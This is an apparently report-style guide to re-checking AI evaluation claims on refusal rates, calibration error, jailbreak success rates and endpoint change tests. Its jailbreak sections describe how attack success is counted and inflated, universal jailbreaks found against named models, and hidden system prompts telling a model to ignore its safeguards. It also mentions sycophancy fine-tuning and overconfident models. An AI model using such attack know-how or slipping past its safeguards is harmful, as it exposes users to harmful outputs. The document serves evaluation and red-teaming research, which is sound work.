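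The same tolerance won't suit every refusal rate. If a model refuses 3% of harmless requests, a test with separate prompts and a tolerance of 3 percentage points needs only about 554 prompts per group, but it could pass a system whose unnecessary refusals had nearly doubled.

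## Re-measuring calibration

Suppose the first group also asked example-model-2026-02-10 several thousand factual questions in March, had it state its confidence in each answer as a percentage, and reported an expected calibration error of 4.2%. To check this result, the second group needs a confidence figure for every answer and a judgment of whether it was right.

In symbols, a model is calibrated if, for every level of confidence $p$,

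$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

Few answers will have a confidence of exactly 83%, so testers sort the $N$ answers into $M$ confidence bands and average the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in band $m$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. The *Brier score* does without bands. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

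$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both, but they can rank models differently. Take a test on which a model gets every easy question right and 60% of the hard ones, with equal numbers of each:

| Confidence the model reports | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on easy questions, 60% on hard ones | 0 | 0.12 |
| 80% on every question | 0 | 0.16 |
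| 100% on every question | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A model that reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to double-check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can bring its ECE close to zero this way, whereas only probabilities that match the true frequencies minimise the Brier score. If an update moved a model from the first row to the second, re-measuring its ECE would not reveal a problem.

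The choice of bands also affects the result, because errors inside a band can cancel. Suppose half the answers in a band have 82% confidence and are right 90% of the time, while the other half have 88% confidence and are right 80% of the time. Confidence and accuracy both average 85%, so the band shows no gap, even though each half is off by 8 points. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives the general result that averaging within bands can understate the true error but never overstate it. The second group therefore has to use the first group's bands.

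Re-measuring calibration also requires using the same rule for what counts as correct. This is simple for multiple-choice questions, but longer answers need a judge and a cut-off. Muhamed and colleagues, for example, counted an answer as correct if a Claude model gave it a quality score of 4 or 5. A stricter cut-off would have made the same stated confidence look more excessive.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

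Testers get confidence figures in several ways. Some APIs return *token probabilities*, the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it chose and to the most likely alternatives. Documentation usually calls them "logprobs", because the API returns their logarithms. On a multiple-choice question, the tester can read off the probability of the letter "B". For a longer answer, the tester multiplies the probabilities of all its tokens, and often corrects for length by taking the nth root of the product, where n is the number of tokens. If an answer has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, the confidence is 60% without the correction and 95% with it.

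The tester can instead ask the model for a percentage, as the first group did, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If eight out of ten answers name the same city, the confidence is 80%. Lowering the temperature raises this second figure without making the answers more accurate.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated percentages, or the reverse. A claim about one therefore can't be tested by measuring the other. If the June group replaced the stated percentages with token probabilities and got an ECE of 10%, it would have a new finding about the model, but the finding would not be evidence for or against the 4.2% claim.

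Even small differences in method can change a model's measured calibration when its weights stay the same. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) measured the confidence of a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the probabilities it gave to the answer letters. Its ECE was 0.182 when the model saw the options in one order, and 0.032 when the researchers averaged its probabilities over four orders. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented by the user. A checker who pastes the March answers into new conversations and asks how likely they are to be right may therefore get lower percentages than the first group did.

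Repeated answers can be used to estimate token probabilities in one case. If a model answers with a single letter, without reasoning first, and the provider samples at temperature 1 with no other restriction, the share of "B" answers approaches the token probability of "B" as the number of samples grows. A precise estimate takes many samples. With 100 per question, the estimate of a true probability of 80% will typically be off by about 4 percentage points.

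### When the provider stops returning token probabilities

A tester can ask any model for a percentage, but can see its token probabilities only if the provider releases them. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) wanted these probabilities as a cheap way to detect changes in a model, so they requested them from every endpoint they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned the probabilities, including endpoints for all the available xAI models, several OpenAI models such as the GPT-4.1 series, and open-weight families such as Llama and Qwen. These endpoints gave probabilities for only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, so a tester could not always see the probability of every answer letter.

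Access to the newest models from the large developers has since become much narrower:

- **OpenAI:** OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow that setting, which rules the probabilities out for both. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do allow it.
- **xAI:** According to xAI's *Chat Completions*, models from grok-4.20 onwards don't support token probabilities, and the API silently ignores requests for them.
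- **Google:** The company introduced the feature on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025, as Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users of two preview models reported that it had stopped working from one day to the next. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug, and the reply was that Gemini 3 models no longer return the probabilities.
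- **Anthropic:** Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the relevant fields as "ignored" when developers use software written for OpenAI's API to reach Claude.

A measurement based on token probabilities may therefore become impossible to repeat even while the model is still available and unchanged. If the first group saved the probabilities, others can recompute the ECE with different bands or look for mistakes, but they can't check whether the model would still produce the same probabilities. Because xAI silently ignores the request, a script that uses an alias will keep receiving normal answers after the alias moves to a newer model, but the confidence data will be missing.

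Switching off reasoning on GPT-6 Luna to get the probabilities doesn't help with a claim about Luna at medium effort, because reasoning may change both the answer and the confidence. Developers also have to remove the temperature setting when reasoning is on, so a tester who relies on agreement among repeated answers can't control the randomness. Stated percentages are the safer choice for a claim that people should still be able to check in a year, but they depend on the wording of the request, so the first group has to publish that wording exactly.

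### A different mix of questions

Suppose the second group asks for stated percentages in the same words, but writes its own questions, and these turn out to be harder. The model behaves exactly as it did in March:

| Average confidence in the band | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers in March | Share of answers in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93% | 2 points | 60% | 30% |
| 75% | 70% | 5 points | 30% | 30% |
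| 55% | 40% | 15 points | 10% | 40% |

The March ECE is

$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 15 = 4.2 \text{ points},$$

and the June ECE is

$$0.3 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 15 = 8.1 \text{ points}.$$

The error has nearly doubled because more answers fall in the band where the model was always worst. The same shift also raises the Brier score, from 0.129 to 0.188 if every answer in a band has that band's average confidence.

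The best way to avoid this is to reuse the March questions. If that is impossible, the second group can apply the March shares to its own gaps, which brings the figure back to 4.2. This works only if the new questions in each band are like the old ones. Some models also hardly use the lower bands. When Muhamed and colleagues asked models how confident they were, more than 73% of the responses came with the highest confidence available, though only 40% to 69% were right. For such models, a harder set of questions would lower the accuracy of the top band and leave the shares almost unchanged, so reweighting would correct very little.

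In the same study, calibration also varied with the type of response. The benchmark includes some questions that models should decline to answer, and the models' ECE ranged from 0.226 to 0.519 when they declined and from 0.406 to 0.580 when they answered. A test set with more unanswerable questions could therefore make the same model look better calibrated. The groups should match their questions by type as well as difficulty, and publish the gap for each type.

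### Gaps that arise by chance

ECE also depends on the number of answers, even when the questions are of exactly the same kind. Take a perfectly calibrated model that is right about 80% of the time, and sort its answers into ten bands of 20, all with a confidence near 80%. In a band of $n$ answers, the observed accuracy will miss the true accuracy $p$ by an average of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \approx 0.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{20}} \approx 0.07.$$

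Some bands will come out too high and others too low, but these errors don't cancel because ECE averages their absolute sizes. The measured ECE will be about 7% even though the model's true error is zero. With 2,000 answers in each band, it falls to about 0.7%. If the first group had used 20,000 questions and the second group 200, the calibration error would appear to have grown tenfold even though the system hadn't changed.

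Subtracting the 7 points would not correct the bias, because its size depends on how badly calibrated the model is. If the model were 5 points overconfident in every band, the test with 200 answers would show about 8% on average, so the bias would be only 3 points. The test could hardly tell this model from a perfectly calibrated one. Simulations in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) also found that the bias grew as the true error shrank. The paper compared seven ways of estimating the error and concluded that the choice between two of the better ones depends on how miscalibrated one expects the model to be. A checker who uses a corrected estimator therefore has to apply it to the March answers as well.

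*V-ECE* (2026) avoids the upward bias by using separate data for two steps. In a simple version with bands, the tester uses half the answers to decide whether the model is overconfident or underconfident in each band, and the other half to measure the gap in that direction. A wrong guess about the direction lowers the total, so chance gaps cancel on average for a perfectly calibrated model. The method can underestimate the error instead, especially when small samples lead to wrong guesses.

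The Brier score is easier to use for comparing March with June. It is an ordinary average over questions, so a small sample makes it noisier but doesn't push it upwards. If both groups asked the same questions, the second group can subtract the squared errors question by question and run a paired test, or an equivalence test with a tolerance, as it did for refusals. The second group still has to calculate the ECE, because that is what the claim was about. The Brier score also changes when accuracy changes, so a significant difference doesn't show that calibration got worse.

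### Test questions that end up in training data

Reusing the March questions is a problem if the developer has since trained on them. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) distinguishes a model's calibration error on its training data from its error on new data. Once some of the test questions are in the training data, a re-check measures a mixture of the two errors.

The result can be flattering. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on every question and is right 75% of the time, an error of 15 points. The developer then trains a new version on a third of the questions, and it gets all of those right with 100% confidence. On the remaining two-thirds nothing changes, so the ECE is

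$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 15 = 10 \text{ points}.$$

An overconfident model that has learned the answers to some of the test questions can look better calibrated, though it is as overconfident as before on questions it hasn't seen. Measured calibration error can also rise. If a perfectly calibrated model states 80% confidence on every question and learns the answers to a third of them without becoming more confident, its accuracy rises to about 87% and it appears underconfident by about 7 points.

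Asking more of the same questions doesn't solve this. Muhamed and colleagues prove a bound on the error of a fixed test set, but the bound becomes useless once the shift caused by memorisation is as large as the tolerable error, whatever the size of the set. They recommend generating fresh questions for each round, but these may differ in difficulty, which brings back the problem of the question mix. A private half, like the one the first group kept for its refusal test, avoids both problems as long as it stays private.

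### What changes a model's calibration

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, is the best-known cause of changes in calibration. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 compared the model before and after this stage and found that calibration had worsened. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes one likely reason. Developers often train a model with a second model that scores its answers, and these scoring models tend to give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are right.

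More recent experiments found that further training can worsen or improve calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) studied training that rewards a model for answers a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. The models already had an ECE above 0.3 on maths benchmarks, and the training made them more overconfident. But *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used the model's own token-level confidence as the reward, and this improved calibration without reducing accuracy. A checker who learns that a provider has retrained a model therefore can't infer whether its ECE rose or fell.

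The effect may also be too small to detect. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to agree with wrong answers planted in the prompt. On 1,000 questions, the trained model's ECE was 0.006 higher than the original model's, a difference well within chance (p = 0.41). The paper's title overstates this result. But the experiment doesn't show that the training was harmless either, because with 1,000 answers in ten equal bands, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.03 by chance alone.

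Hosts can change a model's calibration without any training by quantizing its weights. In *Bits or permutations?*, the 0.6-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.182 with 16-bit weights, 0.183 at 8 bits and 0.332 at 4 bits. At 4 bits, its average confidence was still 68%, but its accuracy had fallen from 49% to 35%. In some other models, the confidence itself fell. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that average confidence mostly changed little, though it fell by 13% on one dataset and 11% on another in a 4-bit version of Llama 2 7B. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which 4-bit weights did the most damage on questions where the original model was already unsure. The change might therefore not show up on an easy test set.

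A different way of reading the model's confidence might also change the result. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, *Bits or permutations?* found that 4-bit weights raised the ECE from 0.240 to 0.284 when the model saw the options in one order, but only from 0.084 to 0.086 after averaging over four orders. Two checkers could therefore test the same pair of endpoints and reach opposite conclusions about whether calibration had changed, and both would be right about the quantity they measured.

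These experiments mostly used small models that researchers could run themselves. Developers could supply calibration results for hosted models, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. An outsider who measures a higher ECE after a version update usually has no official figure for either version to compare it with.

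## Re-measuring vulnerability to jailbreaks

Suppose the first group also attacked example-model-2026-02-10 in March and reported that it "can be jailbroken". The second group first has to find out which of three claims this is, because different evidence bears on each:

| Kind of claim | Example | What confirms it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | An attack obtained a forbidden answer at least once | A log of the attack and the answer | Proof that the log is false, that the answer was harmless or that another system gave it |
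| Fixed set | These attacks succeed on 30% of requests | A similar rate for the same attacks on the same configuration, with the same number of attempts and the same judge | A clearly different rate under those conditions |
| Budget | An attacker with 20 hours and an ordinary account succeeds half the time | A similar rate among comparable attackers with the same budget | A clearly different rate among enough such attackers |

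A logged success proves an existence claim about the system that the first group tested, and even 1,000 failures with the same attack in June would not refute it. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish such an "existence proof" from measurement, and point out that people who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses often don't intend to measure anything. One success doesn't show how often an attack works, so the other two kinds of claim need a rate.

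### Counting attempts

The name *attack success rate* (ASR) suggests the share of attacks that succeed. Usually it means the share of harmful *requests* for which at least one attempt succeeded. With $n$ requests and $K$ attempts at each,

$$\mathrm{ASR}_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{at least one of the } K \text{ attempts at request } i \text{ succeeds}\big].$$

If the attempts at a request are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts and 98% over 400. At the same 1% chance, if the first group made 90 attempts at each request and the second made ten, the first would find an ASR of about 60% and the second about 10%, even if the model had not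 changed.

The second group can't reliably convert one figure into the other, because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose half the requests succeed on 2% of attempts and the other half never do. The average is still 1% per attempt, but the ASR over 90 attempts is 42%, not 60%.

These differences between requests explain why a higher temperature raised the ASR over 49 responses but mostly left the success rate of a single response unchanged in Chouldechova and colleagues' tests of two Llama 2 models. The researchers collected 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 combinations of sampling settings. The higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed, but it also gave a small chance to requests that had almost never succeeded before, and repeated attempts help those requests most. As an extreme example, if 20 requests always succeed and 80 never do, the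 ASR is 20% whether the attacker makes one attempt or 49. If every request instead succeeds 20% of the time, the ASR is 20% for one attempt and almost 100% for 49.

Repeated attempts can also make an attack look more effective than it is. A large study reported an attack success rate of 88% for its best jailbreak on a Llama 2 model, with about 50 attempts per request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests to the model 50 times each without a jailbreak, at a very high temperature, and got 83%. They used a different judge, so the five-point difference means little. Anyone who claims that a jailbreak works should therefore also send the plain requests equally often, with the same settings.

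### When every attempt fails

Suppose the second group makes 300 independent attempts in June and none succeeds. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%.$$

The 95% upper limit on the success rate is therefore about 1%. For other numbers of attempts, if all of them fail, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. A rate just below 1% would still give an attacker with 90 attempts a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once, so 300 failed attempts don't show that the model is safe from a persistent attacker.

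The limit applies only to attacks and requests like those the group sampled. Fifty attempts at each of six requests provide little evidence about a seventh. The results also depend on who assembles the attacks. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes tests in which FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. FAR.AI counted an attack as a *universal jailbreak* if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cybersecurity. On xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks (6%) and 385 of the expert-guided ones (77%) met this threshold.

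FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This puts the 95% upper limit on the share of random attacks that are universal jailbreaks at about 0.3%. An attack that worked on 70% of requests would not have counted, so the models may still have given many harmful answers. FAR.AI also puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and "above $14,200" for Fable 5 and Sol. If $14,200 is what the unsuccessful search cost, that last conclusion is slightly too strong, because a search of that size would fail about 6% of the time even if a universal jailbreak cost $5,000 to find on average.

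OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing, often within hours. This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result, because UK AISI had much more access to the safeguards and OpenAI had worked on the reported jailbreaks by the time it launched the model.

### Judges that disagree

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight kinds of attack on three small open-weight models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), using the same 50 harmful requests throughout. They compared three judges. The simplest counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third was a larger language model, Qwen3 30B, instructed to consider whether the response refused and how specific and convincing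 it was.

For one family of attacks, the phrase list counted 144 of 150 cases as successes, or 96.0%. The success rate was 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under the language model. This family ranked first among the eight under the phrase list and the classifier, and last under the language model. The researchers read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 merely restated the request, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help anyone do anything harmful.

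For another kind of attack, the language model was more lenient than the classifier, counting 56 successes in 150 cases while the classifier counted none. The study can't show which judge was most accurate, because the researchers didn't check any of them systematically against human labels. When an attack produced several responses, the judges also differed in how they chose which one counted. Even so, a checker who changed only the judge could turn a confirmation into a refutation.

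Nguyen and colleagues also sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 without any attack. With one response per request, all three judges found no successes. With 100 responses per request, the ASR was 100% under the phrase list, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the language model. A model that complied with each request 0.7% of the time would produce an ASR of about 50% over 100 attempts per request, but would probably show no successes with one attempt per request.

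However, a judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts in the same way. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, the measured ASR over 100 attempts will be 63% even for a model that never gives a harmful answer. One researcher's informal reading put the true figure for Llama 2 at about 42%, so at least some of the successes were probably real. The second group should therefore test its judge on whole series of attempts as well as on single responses.

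Judges can differ widely on the same responses. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared automatic judges with the majority votes of people on 596 responses. A specialised classifier caught 97% of the jailbreaks that people voted successful, but 16% of the responses it flagged were not successes, so it counted about 17% more successes than people did. Three general language models used as judges caught between 6% and 65%, and the worst counted fewer than a tenth as many successes as people did.

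Gao recommends correcting the ASR for the judge's false alarms. If the judge misses most successes, correcting only for false alarms makes the ASR even less accurate, so a checker has to correct for misses too. Misses also raise the upper limit on the true success rate when the judge finds no successes. If the judge in the 300-attempt test caught only 6% of successes, that limit would be about 17% instead of 1%.

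A language-model judge that was accurate in March may not be accurate in June. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that these judges often performed close to chance on attacks and target models that differed from those used to validate them. A provider's fix can introduce this kind of difference if it changes how the model refuses requests.

### Fixed attack sets and their limits

If the first group shared its exact attacks, the second group can send them again. Otherwise it has to rebuild them from a written description, and small errors usually make an attack weaker. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt published attacks and examined the six that fell furthest short of their reported success rates. Their average shortfall fell from 16.2 percentage points to 7.6 after another round of work on the code. One of the six didn't improve, probably because of details such as message formatting,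 length limits and the provider's own behaviour.

The second group can check its rebuilt attacks on an open-weight model that the original paper also tested. If the attacks reach the published success rate there but fail on the hosted model, faulty code is less likely to be the cause.

Even an exact copy of an attack set becomes less informative with time. OpenAI reports that it has strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with each launch since February 2026, and any developer can train a model on published attacks or build filters for them. If the ASR of a March attack set falls from 30% to 2%, the provider has dealt with those attacks, but a new attack might still work 30% of the time. A checker can keep the old set to measure change on the same attacks, and add a separate set of recent attacks to find out whether the model has become harder to jailbreak.

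When OpenAI publishes results for a new model, it similarly tests the latest versions of its older models again. It warns that scores from earlier reports are generally not comparable because policies, graders and test sets have changed. Retesting gives readers a fairer comparison between current models, but it doesn't show whether the earlier scores were right.

A fixed set can also be too easy or too hard to show a change. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models and always took the most probable next token. All four models had an ASR of 0%. They then used the models' token probabilities to estimate how likely each model was to produce a harmful response if sampled, and the models' averages ranged from 0.4% to 21.1%. When they applied 18 known attacks and sampled 100 responses for each request-attack pair,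 three of the models reached an ASR of 100%.

A model could therefore become much more vulnerable to jailbreaks while its ASR stays at 0%, or much less vulnerable while its ASR stays at 100%. Few new hosted models return token probabilities, so outsiders can rarely use Kapoor and colleagues' method on them. They can instead report the share of single attempts that succeed, which is less likely to reach 0% or 100%.

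### Repairs after disclosure

Jailbreak claims are more exposed to instability than claims about refusals or calibration. Publishing a working jailbreak gives the provider a reason to block it, which would make the claim out of date, whereas a report of a good calibration score gives the provider no particular reason to change anything.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 records a repair of this kind. An automated search had found a jailbreak that completed 10.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with all safeguards running. After OpenAI added further protections, the same jailbreak completed none. Someone who knew only the 10.0% figure and tested the repaired system would have found 0% and might have concluded that the original measurement was wrong. The same could happen with the Amazon technique on Fable 5.

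A failed re-check is weak evidence against a report if the provider would probably have fixed a real flaw by then. Suppose someone is 80% confident in a report of an attack that works every time, and expects providers to fix 95% of such flaws before the re-check. If the attack then fails, their confidence should fall only to 79%, because this result was nearly as likely if the report was true as if it was false. If they expected providers to fix only 10% of such flaws, the same result should lower their confidence to 29%.

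The best time for a second team to reproduce an attack is therefore before the first team tells the provider. The second team can then confirm that the attack worked, and a later failure is more likely to reflect a repair. Re-checking after disclosure is still useful, because if the attack works again, users know they remain exposed.

A repair can also block a reported attack without blocking variants of it. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. If the original attack now fails every time but a slightly altered one succeeds, the fixed-set claim no longer holds for the current system, though the claim that a skilled attacker can break it within a few hours may still be true.

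Some jailbreak findings concern versions of a model that the public never used. Four private organisations tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month from 3 June 2026, and OpenAI states that it addressed all their findings before launch. Outsiders cannot confirm those findings by testing the released model, because the attacks worked on earlier versions.

### Attackers who adapt

In adaptive testing, the attacker decides what to try next after seeing the model's last response. Even if the second group starts in the same way as the first, one different response can lead it to a different series of attacks. Resending the first group's messages in order wouldn't repeat the test either, because some of them were replies to responses that the model may not give this time.

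The second group can repeat the budget, but it needs to know how many requests, hours and dollars the attackers could spend, what skills and tools they had, what they could see of the safeguards, and when they had to stop. The number of responses alone isn't enough. Nguyen and colleagues changed the limits for two kinds of attack on Vicuna. Originally, one had an ASR of 32% with a single response per request, and the other had an ASR of 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When each could produce at most five responses, the first rose to 66% and the second fell to 16%. The second attack also had one starting point instead of five, so the number of responses didn't necessarily cause the reversal.

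Human attackers are hard to match. OpenAI observes that its outside testers build up knowledge and techniques over successive launches, so the same people don't bring the same skill to a later test. They may also have access that nobody else can get. UK AISI's testers could read the reasoning of GPT-5.6's safety monitor and the exact wording of its policies, and see the classifiers' decisions during testing. In other testing, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased safeguard prototypes and models with some guardrails removed, and switched off selected protections. An outsider repeating the test with an ordinary account would be a weaker attacker, and would often be testing a different configuration.

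A single team's result is also weak evidence of how often such teams succeed, however many messages the team sends, because the unit in a budget claim is one attacker's complete attempt. If three comparable teams each spend 20 hours and all fail, the 95% upper limit on the chance that such a team succeeds is 63%. About 59 teams would all have to fail to bring that limit down to 5%.

Few organisations could pay for 59 skilled teams, but an automated attacker can start from scratch many times. If the group uses one, it has to keep the same versions of the attacking model, the target and the judge. Some automated searches are still too expensive for outsiders. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

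Publishing the success rate at several budgets makes a later check easier, since a group that can make only ten attempts per request can compare its result with the first group's rate at ten. OpenAI publishes such a curve for GPT-5.6, but it ran the test without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the released product. Someone who attacked the product would probably succeed less often, which wouldn't refute OpenAI's figures. OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and its own programme of testing and repair. To test that comparison, a checker needs to know the attackers' budgets and which safeguards were in use.

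### Keeping evidence without publishing attacks

For a refusal test, the first group could publish half its prompts. A working attack and the answer it obtained are more dangerous to publish. But if the group keeps no evidence, then once the vulnerability is fixed, nobody will be able to tell whether the attack ever worked.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping every prompt and response in order, including failed calls and retries, with a running total of the resources used and the scores that led the attacker to stop. The group running the test can restrict access to the text and still publish a table showing, for each request, whether an attack succeeded and on which attempt. Readers could then calculate the attack success rate after 10 or 50 attempts without seeing the attacks.

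A public hash of the archive, like the one in the record of the 92% claim, doesn't prove that the named model wrote the responses, because someone could have invented them before computing the hash. A statement from the team that reproduced the attack before disclosure is better evidence, as is the provider's acknowledgement with the date of the repair, and neither has to describe the technique.

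A severity rating could also tell readers how serious the finding was. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, has released the first version of a common framework for rating jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards. Readers would still have to trust whoever had seen the evidence.

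## Testing whether the endpoint has changed

By June the second group may have measured an 88% refusal rate and a higher calibration error, and found that a jailbreak no longer works, but it still doesn't know whether example-model-2026-02-10 is the system the first group measured in March. A *change test* can provide evidence about this without using the disputed numbers. The checker sends the same prompts in March and June, saves the responses, and works out how often one unchanged system would produce two sets of responses that differ this much.

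### A permutation test

*Model Equality Testing* treats the endpoint as unchanged if its output distribution on the test prompts is the same in both months. The checker has only samples from each distribution, so comparing them is a two-sample problem.

A permutation test is a simple way to test whether the endpoint has changed. Suppose the checker sends the same prompt four times in March and four times in June, and counts the words in each response. The March responses have 41, 44, 46 and 49 words, and the June responses have 47, 52, 53 and 56.

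1. Choose a measure of difference. The average length is 45 words in March and 52 in June, so the gap is 7 words.
2. Pool the eight lengths and ignore the month that each came from.
3. Split the pool into two groups of four in every possible way. There are 70 ways, and each has its own gap.
4. Count the splits with a gap of at least 7 words. Four of the 70 have one, so the p-value is 5.7%.

If nothing changed between March and June, the months are arbitrary labels and the real split was no more likely than any other. A gap at least this large would then occur 5.7% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. Even if every June response had been longer than every March response, the p-value would have been 2 in 70, or 2.9%, so four responses a month can't provide strong evidence of a change. With ten a month there are 184,756 possible splits, and a computer usually tries a random sample of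 them.

Length is a crude measure, because a model could change everything it writes and keep to 50 words. *Model Equality Testing* counts the positions at which two responses have the same character. It then computes

$$\text{distance} = \bar k_{\text{March, March}} + \bar k_{\text{June, June}} - 2\,\bar k_{\text{March, June}},$$

where each $\bar k$ is the average number of matches between two responses from the months shown. If two responses from the same month match at 12 positions on average, and a March response matches a June response at only 9, the distance is $12 + 12 - 18 = 6$. The shuffling works as before, with this distance in place of the gap in length.

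Shuffling assumes that an unchanged system would have produced interchangeable responses. If all the March responses came from one quiet night and all the June ones from a busy afternoon, the difference in server load could set off a sensitive test. That difference would be real, but it also occurs between Monday night and Tuesday afternoon, so detecting it wouldn't show that the system had changed since March.

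### What to collect when making the claim

The first group has to collect the March baseline while it measures the refusal rate, because nobody can collect it in June. It needs to use a fixed set of prompts, collect several responses to each, and save the raw text with every space intact. If the endpoint still returns token probabilities, the group should save those too. It should spread the requests across its three days of testing and different hours of the day, so that the baseline includes the endpoint's ordinary variation.

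The first group can then use the test to compare its own data from 3 March and 5 March. If the test finds a difference, either the system changed during the evaluation or the test reacts to ordinary noise, and the group should know this before it publishes.

Open-weight models are an exception, because the checker can download the weights in June and generate as many reference responses as the test needs. However, these responses show how the published model behaves, which may differ from how the host was running it in March.

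### Comparing whole responses

In simulations with ten responses to each of 25 prompts, the character-matching test caught a median of 77.4% of alterations such as compressed weights and hidden watermarks. The researchers also tried it on 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, using Meta's published weights as the reference. Eleven endpoints differed from the reference, including all four that Perplexity ran. Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test. The researchers disclose that one of them co-founded Together AI and state that the company didn't see the work before publication. The results are two years old and don't show how any of the hosts behaves now, but they established that an outsider could find such differences for less than a dollar an endpoint.

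*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Stability Monitor that repeats this kind of comparison every few hours. It collects 800 very short responses to fixed prompts and turns each into a list of numbers with an embedding model, which gives similar texts similar numbers. It then applies a permutation test to the distances between the old and new lists. When the researchers altered a model on their own server, the system detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and compressed weights at the next hourly check. A small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks to detect.

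Other tests compare a host's responses with those from a local copy of the model. The *rank-based uniformity test*, introduced in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), needs only one response from the host for each prompt. The checker generates 100 more on the local copy and ranks all 101 by how predictable their words are to the local model. If the host runs the same model, its response is as likely to rank 5th as 95th, so over many prompts its ranks should spread evenly. The test reliably caught hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safeguards but, like the character-matching test, mostly missed weights compressed to 8 bits.

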